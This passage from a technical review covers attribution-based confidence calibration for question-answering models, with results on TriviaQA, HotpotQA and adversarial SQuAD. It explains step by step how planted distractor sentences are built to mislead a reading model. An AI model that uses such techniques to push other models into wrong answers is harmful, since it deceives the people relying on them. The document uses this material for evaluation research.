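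### Two answers with the same probability

In an invented example of what the sums can add, a model answers the question "In what year did Halden open its second mill?" from two different passages.

- Passage 1: "Halden opened its second mill in 1871. Corwen opened its second bank in 1884." The model answers 1871, which is right.
- Passage 2: "Halden opened its second mill in 1871. Corwen opened its second mill in 1884." The model answers 1884, which is wrong.

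The answer has a probability of 0.90 in both cases, and the next four probabilities also match. A SHAP explanation with a masked baseline of 0.10 gives the following features.

| Input to the calibrator | Passage 1 (right) | Passage 2 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Passage length, with punctuation | 16 | 16 |
| Proper nouns in the question | 1 | 1 |
| Common nouns in the passage | 2 | 2 |
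| Attribution to proper nouns in the question | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Attribution to the whole question | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Attribution to the passage, without the answer | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Attribution to the answer | 0.10 | 0.15 |

MaxProb and the seven-input calibrator both rank the two answers equally. The 85-input calibrator can't separate them either, because "bank" and "mill" are both common nouns and the two passages have the same number of words of every type. Only the attribution sums differ. In the second case, the name "Halden" contributed little, and the model seems to have matched "opened its second mill" regardless of whose mill it was.

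A forest can use this only after training on labelled answers. Suppose the training set has 500 answers. In 180 of them, the proper nouns in the question receive less than 0.15, and 80 of those answers are right. Of the other 320, 260 are right. A tree that splits at 0.15 would give the answer from passage 2 a 0.44 chance of being right and the answer from passage 1 a 0.81 chance. The lower group still contains many right answers because a model often doesn't need the name. If a passage mentions only one mill and one date, the model can ignore "Halden" and still answer correctly.

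Ye and Durrett illustrate their method with two questions from Adversarial SQuAD, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The LIME attributions to proper nouns in the question and to verbs in the passage distinguish the two. Ye and Durrett report that answers are generally more reliable when the model relies strongly on certain kinds of words in the question, such as proper nouns.

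Earlier evidence had pointed the same way. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients to find which question words mattered to a SQuAD model. Adding a misleading sentence to the passage fooled the model in 508 of 1,000 cases that it had originally answered correctly. These attacks failed 63% of the time when the misleading sentence lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise. For example, the model gave little weight to "Super" in a question about Super Bowl XXIV, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed its answer.

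The two studies measure slightly different things. Mudrakarta and colleagues computed attributions on the original passage and used them to predict the effect of adding a sentence. A calibrator has only the passage with the misleading sentence already in it, and the attributions are for whichever answer the model has chosen.

### Reliance on words shared with the question

A person who suspects the model of matching words would want a more direct measure, namely how much the answer depended on passage words that also occur in the question. The attribution framework can express this as a share:

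R = Σ |φᵢ| over passage tokens that also occur in the question / Σ |φᵢ| over all passage tokens

The absolute values are needed because signed scores can produce meaningless shares. The table below breaks down the passage totals of the two mill examples by word. Words not listed have a score of zero.

| Word in the passage | Passage 1 (answer 1871, right) | Passage 2 (answer 1884, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
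| Halden | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| opened (first sentence) | 0.05 | 0 |
| second (first sentence) | 0.02 | 0 |
| mill (first sentence) | 0.06 | 0 |
| the date that was not chosen | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Corwen | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| opened (second sentence) | 0 | 0.12 |
| second (second sentence) | 0 | 0.09 |
| bank or mill (second sentence) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Sum of scores | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sum of absolute scores | 0.30 | 0.45 |

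If "opened" counts as a match for "open", the shared words in passage 1 are "Halden", "opened", "second" and "mill". Their scores add up to 0.25, which is 125% of the signed total. Dividing by the sum of absolute scores instead gives a share of 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83. In passage 2 the share is 0.37 / 0.45 = 0.82. The model relied on shared words almost equally when it was right and when it was wrong.

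Ye and Durrett used overlap for natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, but not for question answering. They marked whether each token appears in both sentences, because word overlap was known to sway these models strongly. With two segments, 25 tags and two overlap values, they got 2 + 2 × 25 × 2 = 102 properties and a calibrator with 206 inputs. The same scheme for question answering would give 153 properties and 313 inputs, with only 500 labelled answers to learn from. Recording overlap as a single share would add only one feature.

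Several results suggest that a high share is a good sign. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) counted how many question words occur in each sentence of a passage, after removing word endings and common words such as "the". In most datasets, a large proportion of answers lay in the sentence with the highest count. On most datasets with extracted answers, a baseline model also did better on the questions whose answers lay in that sentence. *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (2021) reports that BERT models did worse on SQuAD questions when a low proportion of the question's words occurred in the passage.

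A planted distractor reverses this, because a model fooled by one would probably get a high overlap share. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) built misleading sentences out of the questions themselves. Their program replaced nouns and adjectives with antonyms, swapped names and numbers for similar ones, inserted a fake answer and turned the result into a statement, which crowdworkers then tidied up. The words the program didn't replace still match the question. When such a sentence changed a model's right answer to a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

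Models also withstood the same attack more often when the question shared words with the true evidence. Jia and Liang found that, for one of their models, four consecutive words of the question appeared verbatim in the original passage for 41.5% of the questions on which the model withstood the attack and 21.0% of those on which it failed. High reliance on shared words can therefore mean that the model found the right sentence or that it was misled by the wrong one, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

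A calibrator has to learn from labelled answers whether a high share predicts a right or a wrong answer. If the labelled set contains no distractors, the forest will probably learn that a high share predicts a right answer, and it will then raise its confidence in answers that a distractor produced. If the set does contain distractors, the share may be useless on its own, as in the mill example, but useful when combined with other features. Restricted to proper nouns, the share is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40 for passage 1 and 0.02 / 0.45 = 0.04 for passage 2. A distractor can keep the question's verbs, but it can't easily keep all the names without contradicting the passage.

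An overlap feature also needs its own control. Anyone can count the shared words in a text without running the model, so a test of whether the model's reliance on those words adds anything would have to include the plain count in the comparison calibrator.

Lexical overlap may be a less useful feature for stronger models. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports that models depend less on overlap as they grow. In part of the study, annotators rewrote low-overlap SQuAD questions to share more than 85% of their content words with the passage while keeping the meaning. A model that understands the question should answer both versions alike. If larger models mostly do, overlap will help less in telling their errors from their right answers.

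### Which inputs the forests used

For each dataset, Ye and Durrett list the five most important inputs to the LIME version of their calibrator, combining the five answer probabilities into one entry.

| Rank | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attribution to proper nouns in the question | answer probabilities | answer probabilities |
| 2 | attribution to verbs in the passage | answer length | attribution to the question |
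| 3 | answer probabilities | attribution to proper nouns in the question | attribution to wh-words in the question |
| 4 | attribution to common nouns in the question | attribution to wh-words in the question | attribution to the passage |
| 5 | answer length | attribution to the question | attribution to proper nouns in the question |

Attribution to proper nouns in the question is the only attribution feature on all three lists. Ye and Durrett also describe wh-words as generally important, though they are not in the top five for Adversarial SQuAD. None of the 78 features that only describe the text appears in the table. This fits their finding that the 85-input calibrator did little better than the seven-input one.

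Proper nouns are prominent on Adversarial SQuAD because distractors usually contain the wrong name, so a model that used the name in the question is less likely to have chosen a distractor's answer. The verbs probably matter because of how Jia and Liang made the distractors. Their program changes nouns, adjectives, names and numbers but not verbs, so a model that chose the fake answer may well have done so because the verb matched. If the forest associates reliance on passage verbs with wrong answers, it has learned a pattern from one method of making distractors, which might not hold for questions from other sources.

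The role of wh-words is harder to interpret. "Who" or "when" indicates the type of answer, so a model that ignored the word might return a place instead of a date. But a model could also rely on the wh-word too much and pick any date in the passage. Mudrakarta and colleagues saw something like this in a model that answers questions about images. The words it depended on most included "what", "how", "many" and "color", and they suspect it used them to settle the type of answer before choosing among a few likely candidates. An importance ranking doesn't reveal which pattern a forest has learned, because it shows that an input was useful but not whether high values made an answer more or less trustworthy.

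The ranks need some caution because combining five probabilities into one entry moves that entry up the list. Correlated inputs also split the credit, and many of the attribution sums are correlated by construction. For example, attribution to proper nouns in the question is part of attribution to the question. On HotpotQA, the totals for the question and the passage both rank high. They may reflect how much the model relied on each text, or partly the masked baseline that the totals help to reveal.

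Overlap was prominent for natural language inference. One of the two test sets pairs SQuAD questions with single sentences and asks whether the sentence contains the answer, which is close to question answering. The most important input on that set was attribution to overlapping nouns in the second text, followed by two plain counts of overlapping nouns. This is weak evidence that overlap would help a question answering calibrator, because the base model was right on only about half of those pairs, no better than guessing. Since the task has two possible outputs, predicting when the model is wrong also gives the right output, so the calibrator was in effect solving the task itself, relying heavily on the plain counts.

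### What the sums leave out

Sachdeva and colleagues object that adding up the scores by part of speech discards the meaning of individual words. If the question about Halden's second mill had asked about the second red mill, the scores of both adjectives would be added together, and the forest could not distinguish a model that ignored "second", which decides the answer, from one that ignored "red", which may not. "Before" and "after" have the same tag as "of" and "in", though a model that ignores "before" can easily return the wrong year. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore add the averaged embeddings of the most important tokens to the calibrator's inputs.

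Like any scores for single tokens, the sums of attribution scores also miss the connections between words. Pairwise attention scores would record these connections, but they require white-box access, and Ye and Durrett's method is meant for black-box models.

Positive and negative scores can cancel out. If one name in the passage raises the answer's probability by 0.20 and another lowers it by 0.20, the feature is zero, as it would be if neither name had any effect. Errors are likely when a passage contains two strong competing names, so the cancellation hides a useful signal. One remedy is to add a second feature that sums the absolute values. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of models that detect dementia from transcripts of speech, reports both a signed average for the direction of each word's effect and an absolute average for its size.

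In long passages, noise accumulates in a sum of absolute values instead of partly cancelling. Suppose each of a passage's 100 irrelevant words has a random error of about 0.005. If the errors are independent, they shift the signed sum by about 0.05 but raise the absolute sum by about 0.4, which is more than most real effects in the examples above. Noise on irrelevant words also inflates the denominator of the overlap share R. With 500 labelled answers and long TriviaQA passages, signed sums may be safer, even though real positive and negative effects can cancel in them.

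The features also depend on the attribution method. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) links disagreements between methods to their preferences for certain kinds of words and phrases. If one method tends to give more credit to nouns and another to punctuation, their scores summed by part of speech will differ even for the same model and answer. A threshold such as 0.15 for proper nouns would then apply to only one method, and a calibrator trained on LIME scores would need retraining before it could use SHAP scores.

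All the attribution features except the three segment totals depend on an English tagger, and a single tagging mistake can move a large score from one feature to another. People often type search queries without capital letters. If the tagger mistakes "halden" for a common noun, the 0.30 moves from the proper-noun feature to the common-noun feature, and a right answer looks like one in which the name had little effect on the model. If such mistakes are common in the new domain, the forest can partly adapt, because its labelled answers contain the same mistakes. Merging related tags also makes some errors harmless, such as confusing a singular proper noun with a plural one. Other languages would need a different tagger, probably different tags, and a new set of labelled answers.

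## Results when the model meets a new domain

Ye and Durrett tested attribution features on questions from sources the base model had never seen. The base model was RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained longer and with better tuning. They trained it to answer questions on SQuAD alone, where 85.5% of its answers matched the reference exactly and its average F1 was 92.2. Exact match fell to 53.2% on TriviaQA and 50.7% on HotpotQA, and F1 fell to 62.1 and 66.3.

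Ye and Durrett left the base model unchanged. For each dataset, they trained a random forest on the base model's graded answers to 500 randomly drawn questions and tested it on the remaining questions. They averaged the results over 20 random splits. They had chosen the number and depth of the trees beforehand by trying 24 combinations on 400 training and 100 validation questions.

This is a hard test for a calibrator. Much of the benefit in Kamath and colleagues' experiments came from making confidence scores comparable between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Here all the test questions come from the same source, so a calibrator has to separate right answers from wrong ones within it.

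### Gains over MaxProb and gains from attributions

The table shows the coverage-F1 AUC and the average F1 of the most confident quarter of the answers.

| Confidence score | TriviaQA, AUC | TriviaQA, F1 at 25% coverage | HotpotQA, AUC | HotpotQA, F1 at 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 76.7 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 79.7 |
| Seven inputs of Kamath and colleagues | 76.6 | 82.1 | 76.8 | 80.8 |
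| 85 inputs, with text properties | 77.6 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 80.3 |
| 163 inputs, with SHAP attributions | 78.2 | 84.7 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| 163 inputs, with LIME attributions | 78.7 | 85.4 | 78.2 | 82.6 |

The LIME calibrator beat MaxProb by 2.0 points of AUC on TriviaQA and 2.5 on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, the seven inputs lowered AUC by 0.1, while the text properties raised it by 1.0 and the attributions by 1.1. On HotpotQA, the seven inputs raised AUC by 1.1, the text properties lowered it by 0.2 and the attributions raised it by 1.6. Attributions account for a little over half of the total gain on TriviaQA and almost two thirds on HotpotQA.

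Ye and Durrett emphasise the gain over the seven-input calibrator, which is 2.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.4 on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, one point of that gain came from counting parts of speech, so the figure overstates what the explanations contribute.

The seven-input calibrator did no better than MaxProb on TriviaQA by AUC, but it predicted whether each answer was right more accurately (70.6% against 67.0%). The two measures can disagree because AUC depends on how all the answers are ranked, not just on which side of a cut-off each one falls. The seven-input calibrator matched or beat MaxProb at coverages of 25%, 50% and 75%, so it must have done worse elsewhere on the curve, probably among the very most confident answers. The LIME calibrator's predictions were right 72.0% of the time on TriviaQA and 65.7% on HotpotQA, compared with 53% and 51% for always guessing the more common outcome.

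Two points of AUC are easier to judge against the best possible score. A random order would score about the same as the base model's F1, which is 62.1 on TriviaQA and 66.3 on HotpotQA. Given the model's exact-match and F1 scores, a perfect order would score between 89 and 92 on TriviaQA and between 90 and 94 on HotpotQA, depending on how the partial credit is spread. The LIME calibrator closed about a seventh of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect order on each dataset. The share due to attributions was about 8% of the gap on TriviaQA and 10% on HotpotQA.

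### How firm the differences are

Ye and Durrett report the mean and standard deviation of each calibrator's lead over the 85-input control across the 20 splits. LIME led by 1.1 ± 0.2 on TriviaQA and 1.6 ± 0.4 on HotpotQA, while SHAP led by 0.6 ± 0.3 and 1.2 ± 0.3. LIME's mean lead is at least four standard deviations above zero on both datasets, so its attributions must have helped on practically every split.

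The lead is noisier at a single coverage level. At 25% coverage on TriviaQA, it was 1.2 ± 0.8 for LIME and 0.5 ± 0.8 for SHAP. The experiment used 20 sets of 500 labeled questions, but a developer would label only one. If the differences are normally distributed, about one set in fifteen would show no gain from LIME at that coverage.

The splits vary the labelled questions but not the base model, and retraining that model can affect results more. Sachdeva and colleagues trained the same architecture on SQuAD three times. Its F1 on TriviaQA averaged 47.7, with a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with the 62.1 that Ye and Durrett report. The reason for the gap is unclear, but it suggests that a lead of one or two points on one trained model may change on another.

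### Training with fewer labels

Labels are often scarce in a new domain, and Ye and Durrett repeated the experiment with 100 and 300 labelled questions. MaxProb needs no labels, so its coverage-F1 AUC stays at 76.7 on TriviaQA and 75.7 on HotpotQA.

| Dataset and labelled questions | Seven inputs | 85 inputs | 163 inputs, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 100 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| TriviaQA, 300 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 78.2 |
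| TriviaQA, 500 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA, 100 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| HotpotQA, 300 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
| HotpotQA, 500 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

With 100 labeled examples, both calibrators without attributions did worse than MaxProb on both datasets. The LIME calibrator beat MaxProb by 0.5 points on TriviaQA and 0.8 on HotpotQA, which is somewhat surprising because it had 163 inputs and so few examples to learn from.

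Attributions seem to reduce the number of labels a calibrator needs. The LIME calibrator with 100 labels scored almost as well as the 85-input calibrator with 500 (77.2 against 77.6 on TriviaQA, and 76.5 against 76.6 on HotpotQA). When both had the same number of labels, the LIME calibrator's lead was about the same at every size, between 0.8 and 1.1 points on TriviaQA and between 1.4 and 1.6 on HotpotQA. An organisation that pays experts to grade answers might find it cheaper to run the model on masked inputs, as LIME does, than to collect more labels.

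The small-sample results are probably a little optimistic for all the calibrators, because Ye and Durrett kept the forest settings they had tuned with 500 labelled questions, which a developer with only 100 could not do. They also don't report how much these results vary.

### Using a calibrator from another domain

A calibrator would be most convenient if it worked in a new domain without new labels. Ye and Durrett trained calibrators on TriviaQA and tested them on HotpotQA, and vice versa. They also fine-tuned the base model (continued its training) on one dataset and tested it with MaxProb on the other.

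| Approach | Trained on TriviaQA, tested on HotpotQA | Trained on HotpotQA, tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb, no training | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| Seven inputs | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| 85 inputs | 75.0 | 76.9 |
| 163 inputs, LIME | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| Base model fine-tuned on the other dataset | 77.2 | 74.0 |

The LIME calibrator beat MaxProb in both directions of transfer, by 1.3 points on HotpotQA and 1.2 on TriviaQA. On both datasets, it scored higher than a LIME calibrator trained on 100 labeled questions from the target dataset and lower than one trained on 300.

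The 85-input calibrator is a poor baseline here. It seems to have used the text properties to learn patterns that hold only in its training dataset, and it scored below MaxProb on HotpotQA. LIME beat the seven-input calibrator by only 0.3 points on HotpotQA and 0.9 on TriviaQA.

Even those leads deserve caution. The seven-input calibrator scored 77.0 on TriviaQA after training on HotpotQA and 76.6 after training on TriviaQA itself. Training on a different dataset should not work better than training on the target one, so differences of a few tenths are probably noise. Ye and Durrett report no spreads for this test either.

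One proposed explanation for the transfer is that some rules for judging an answer hold in both domains. Consistent with this, attributions to proper nouns and wh-words in the question were among the most important features on both datasets. However, no calibrator transferred to or from adversarial SQuAD.

Fine-tuning was less dependable. A base model fine-tuned on TriviaQA did slightly better than the LIME calibrator on HotpotQA, but one fine-tuned on HotpotQA scored 74.0 on TriviaQA, well below the original model with MaxProb.

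### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

Ye and Durrett also ran a version of the mixed test that Kamath and colleagues had designed. They trained each calibrator on 1,000 SQuAD questions and 1,000 from one foreign dataset. They tested it either on a similar mixture or on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from a foreign dataset that the calibrator had not seen. The AUCs are higher than before because half of the questions come from SQuAD, where the base model is usually right.

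| Foreign dataset in training | Foreign dataset in the test | MaxProb | Seven inputs | 85 inputs | 163 inputs, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.5 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 87.6 | 89.4 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 87.6 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 92.1 |

The LIME calibrator beat MaxProb by 3.6 to 4.9 points, but the attributions' share of that gain varied a lot. They added only 0.4 or 0.5 points when the test contained TriviaQA. Most of the improvement there came from the seven inputs, probably because TriviaQA passages are so much longer than SQuAD's that length alone is enough to identify questions from the new domain, which deserve less confidence.

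HotpotQA passages are closer to SQuAD's in length, which makes the two datasets harder to tell apart. When a calibrator trained with TriviaQA was tested on HotpotQA, which it had not seen, the seven inputs gained only 1.1 points over MaxProb. Attributions added 2.2 points to the 85-input calibrator, their largest contribution on either dataset. This test is the closest to ordinary use, where a developer prepares for one kind of unfamiliar question and users ask another. The calibrator needed 2,000 labelled questions, which required about four million masked runs before it could assess any new answer.

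### Fine-tuning on the same 500 questions

Someone who can change the base model's weights could instead train it on the 500 labelled questions. Ye and Durrett compared the two uses. They fine-tuned the SQuAD model on the questions and used MaxProb as the confidence score. They did the same with a RoBERTa model that had never trained on SQuAD.

| Use of the 500 questions | TriviaQA, F1 at full coverage | TriviaQA, AUC | HotpotQA, F1 at full coverage | HotpotQA, AUC |
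|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME calibrator, base model unchanged | 62.1 | 78.7 | 66.3 | 78.2 |
| SQuAD model fine-tuned, with MaxProb | 64.0 | 77.6 | 70.8 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa without SQuAD training, with MaxProb | 34.8 | 37.6 | 54.8 | 67.0 |

On HotpotQA, fine-tuning the SQuAD model beat the calibrator by 4.3 points. A calibrator can only reorder the answers it receives, while fine-tuning raised the base model's F1 by 4.5 points, perhaps because 500 examples taught the model something about questions that combine two paragraphs. On TriviaQA, fine-tuning raised F1 by only 1.9 points, and the calibrator beat fine-tuning by 1.1 points. Ye and Durrett call this surprising, since fine-tuning had full access to the model's weights.

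Fine-tuning also took far less computation. It made two passes over the 500 questions, so the model processed 1,000 training examples, while the calibrator required about a million masked runs. A fine-tuned model needs only one run for each new question.

Some labels from the new domain can be used to fine-tune the base model and others to train a calibrator. The same labels cannot easily serve both purposes, because a calibrator should learn from answers to questions the base model did not train on. Ye and Durrett did not build a calibrator for the fine-tuned models. Kamath and colleagues found in their mixed test that questions from outside the original domain helped more when used to train the calibrator than when used to train the base model further. However, their test was different and had more labels, and the HotpotQA results in the table above suggest the opposite.

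### Sentence pairs

Ye and Durrett ran the same comparison on natural language inference. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, where it was 87.7% accurate. The two targets were QNLI, which pairs SQuAD questions with single sentences, and MRPC, which asks whether two sentences paraphrase each other. Both tasks have two possible outputs, so a calibrator's accuracy is also its accuracy on the task.

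| Approach | QNLI accuracy | MRPC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 50.5 | 57.0 |
| Calibrator with the class probabilities | 56.7 | 71.5 |
| Text properties added | 74.0 | 71.8 |
| SHAP attributions added | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| LIME attributions added | 75.0 | 73.6 |

On QNLI, most of the improvement came from the text properties, which added 17.3 points. LIME added 1.0 ± 0.4 points, and SHAP added 0.2 ± 0.4, which is no detectable gain. On MRPC, most of the improvement came from learning how to interpret the class probabilities. LIME added 1.8 ± 1.3 points, a larger but much less certain gain than on QNLI. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same 500 examples reached about 80% on both tasks, higher than every calibrator.

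### The cost of the gain

Suppose a system receives 1,000 TriviaQA questions and answers the 250 it is most confident about. LIME's lead of 1.2 points over the 85-input calibrator is then equivalent to three more fully correct answers, and LIME needs about two million masked runs for the 1,000 questions. On HotpotQA, the same number of runs adds between five and six correct answers. If the system instead answers three quarters of the questions, the gain is about six correct answers on TriviaQA and ten on HotpotQA.

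Two million runs of a small model are affordable for some purposes, and a hospital might think three answers worth the money. The more serious objection is that MaxProb and the seven-input and 85-input calibrators each use only one run per question, so comparing against them doesn't show what another method could achieve with 2,048 runs.

The obvious alternative to attribution features is to average an answer's probability over repeated runs. Kamath and colleagues did this with dropout, and 30 runs matched their ordinary calibrator without any labels. Ye and Durrett left dropout out because it needs access to the model's internals. But a black-box user who has already run the model on 2,048 masked copies of the input could give the forest two numbers in place of the 78 attribution sums: the answer's average probability over those copies and a measure of how much it varies. If that worked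 as well, the gain would come from testing whether the answer holds up when parts of the input are masked, and it would matter little which words were important.

More computation does not guarantee a better confidence score. Varshney and colleagues compared dropout averaging, calibrators and a change to the training objective with MaxProb, which uses the model's highest softmax probability as its confidence. They used 17 datasets and included tests of SQuAD-trained models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. No method consistently beat MaxProb by a considerable margin, and the gains outside the training domain were negligible on average. They did not test attribution features.

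Before Ye and Durrett's work, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) had tested a method that takes less computation. In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, they gave the calibrator a summary of what the question and passage were about, made by averaging the base model's final-layer vectors over all tokens. This yields 768 numbers from a single run. They trained the calibrator on SQuAD and HotpotQA questions and tested it on four other datasets, including TriviaQA. AUROC, on a scale of 100, was 56.5 for MaxProb, 60.7 for a version of Kamath and colleagues' calibrator with dropout features, and 64.1 with the averaged vectors alone. Combining the vectors with the dropout calibrator's features raised it to 66.9.

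The best version also included the vectors for a reworded copy of the passage, which Zhang and colleagues made by translating the passage into another language and back. This version scored 68.8, and its coverage at 80% accuracy was 43.9%, compared with 39.7% for the dropout calibrator. The advantage was smaller when Natural Questions replaced HotpotQA in the training data, where the averaged vectors alone scored 69.4, the dropout calibrator 69.2, and the best version 72.1.

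These results can't be compared directly with Ye and Durrett's because the base models, metrics and test sets differ, and Zhang and colleagues trained on several thousand labelled answers. Their vectors also come from inside the base model, but performance fell only slightly when they took the vectors from a general-purpose language model instead, and anyone can run such a model alongside a black box. Ye and Durrett cite this work but did not use it as a baseline.

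For models that generate their answers, the natural way to use extra runs is to ask the same question several times. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) drew 1,000 samples per question from small generative T5 models to estimate how probable each answer was. On SQuAD, AUROC was much worse with too few samples, but the benefit of adding more soon diminished. The 1,000 samples are the same order of magnitude as 2,048 masked runs, though nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same questions.

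A few samples may go a long way with newer models. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, asked three open models that reason at length before answering to state a confidence with each answer. They combined two signals:

confidence = 0.5 × (share of samples that agree with the majority answer) + 0.5 × (average stated confidence of those samples)

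If two samples both give "B", with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Scoring two samples this way, instead of using the confidence stated in a single sample, raised AUROC from 71.3 to 84.2 on mathematics, from 73.8 to 80.2 on other sciences, and from 68.5 to 74.9 on the humanities. Using eight samples added only about two more points outside mathematics.

Run counts are hard to compare across such different models. One sample from a reasoning model can take tens of thousands of steps, one for each token it writes, while RoBERTa reads a question and its passage in a single step. Even so, the gain from a second sample is large enough that an attribution calibrator for reasoning models would need to beat it to justify the compute.

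No later study seems to have compared attribution features with other methods given equal resources. Sachdeva and colleagues appear to have done the only replication. They also found higher AUCs with SHAP features than with the base model's probability alone on both datasets, but they did not control for input properties.

Researchers have mostly moved on to other signals. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) catalogues 35 methods and benchmarks 24 of them. None of the 35 scores input tokens. The most similar method, SPUQ, rewords the whole prompt several times and measures how similar the answers remain, giving more weight to rewordings that stay close to the original. Like Ye and Durrett's method, it uses perturbations, but it computes a confidence score directly from the changed outputs without working out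 which words mattered.

Attributions have since been used on a few related problems. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal, Ye and Durrett, 2022) used them to predict which of several models would do best in a new domain. They helped, but measuring each model's accuracy on a few labelled examples was a surprisingly strong baseline. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) trained a calibrator on the differences between two models' attributions for the same patient records. The calibrator reached an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.533 for the language model's own confidence. That baseline was easy to beat because the language model gave a confidence of 0.937 for every patient.

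Attributions now take less computation. *ContextCite* (2024) fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, but it removes whole sentences instead of single tokens and uses a penalty that sets most scores to exactly zero. In one example it scored 98 sentences with 32 masked runs, while Ye and Durrett used 64 times as many per question. Such a small number of runs is enough only when a few sentences matter to the answer, which is plausible when a model copies the answer from a passage. But a calibrator would need different features to benefit, because features such as "attribution to proper nouns in the question" can't be computed from one score per sentence.

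## Results on adversarial questions

Adding LIME attributions to a calibrator that already had the probabilities and text properties raised coverage-F1 AUC by between one and two points on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and by more than six on adversarial SQuAD. Most of the base model's errors on adversarial SQuAD come from a planted sentence, which attributions are good at detecting. It is much less clear how far this benefit extends to errors with other causes.

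### How the misleading sentences are made

Jia and Liang built each sentence in four steps. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Alter the question, so that the finished sentence can't answer it. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC", a close neighbour in a space of word vectors, and "domestic" becomes its antonym, "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the right one, from a fixed list that covers 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
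3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three more throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

The sentence goes at the end of the passage and does not change the right answer, so it should make no difference to a careful reader.

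A question can have up to five approved sentences. In the main version of the test, Jia and Liang ran each model with each one in turn and counted only its worst answer. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4, compared with about 47 when one approved sentence was picked at random. Human F1 on the same passages fell from 92.6 to 79.5 in the worst-case version but only to 89.2 with a random sentence, because taking the worst of several answers also captures ordinary mistakes.

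The RoBERTa model that Ye and Durrett used is newer and more robust, but its F1 still falls from 92.2 on SQuAD to 68.0 on the adversarial passages.

### Why the probability stays high

In Jia and Liang's best-known example, the question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" According to the passage, John Elway won that game at 38. A model answered "John Elway" but switched to "Jeff Dean" after Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

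Because of the softmax, the start probability depends only on the gaps between the words' raw scores. If "Jeff" scores 3 points more than "John" and every other word is far behind, "Jeff" gets a start probability of 0.95, and with a similar end probability the whole span gets 0.91. If "John", the right answer, had been 3 points ahead, it would also have got 0.91. MaxProb helps when the two sentences are nearly tied, because the probability is then split between them, but it helps very little overall. The most confident quarter of RoBERTa's answers had an average F1 of 72.4, against 68.0 for all of them.

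### Predicting from the original passage whether an attack will work

Before building a calibrator, Ye and colleagues tested whether attributions on the original passage could predict whether the model would resist an attack. They took 276 SQuAD questions, each with more than three approved sentences, and recorded whether a RoBERTa model kept its answer under every attack. They then added up the attributions, computed on the original passage, to the proper nouns and numbers in the question. In "What Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50", these are "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". If the total was above a threshold, they predicted that the model would resist.

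| Score computed on the original passage | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (scale of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common outcome | 52.1 | – |
| The model's confidence | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| SHAP | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| LIME | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| Attention attribution | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 70.0 | 72.1 |

Confidence was only six points better than guessing. LIME, which needed no training beyond choosing one threshold, was more than nine points better than confidence. The two attention methods, which score pairs of tokens, did best, although the layer-wise method beat LIME by only about six questions. Ye and colleagues also tried a method that learns which tokens it can mask and one that measures interactions between tokens. Neither was clearly better than confidence.

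In one example, a question about a typeface, the pairwise scores showed that the model relied on "what typeface" and not on the name "ABC". The model changed its answer when a misleading sentence appeared.

As in the HotpotQA test, each method used the threshold that worked best on the same questions it was tested on. With 276 questions and one number to tune, this probably inflates the results only a little, including those for confidence. The remaining 30% of wrong predictions show that a sum over names is a crude summary of how a model reads a question.

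### Results with a trained calibrator

A deployed calibrator has to judge the model's answer from one passage, which may contain a planted sentence, without access to the original passage. Ye and Durrett tested this case with the same design they used on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and every passage in the test contained a misleading sentence.

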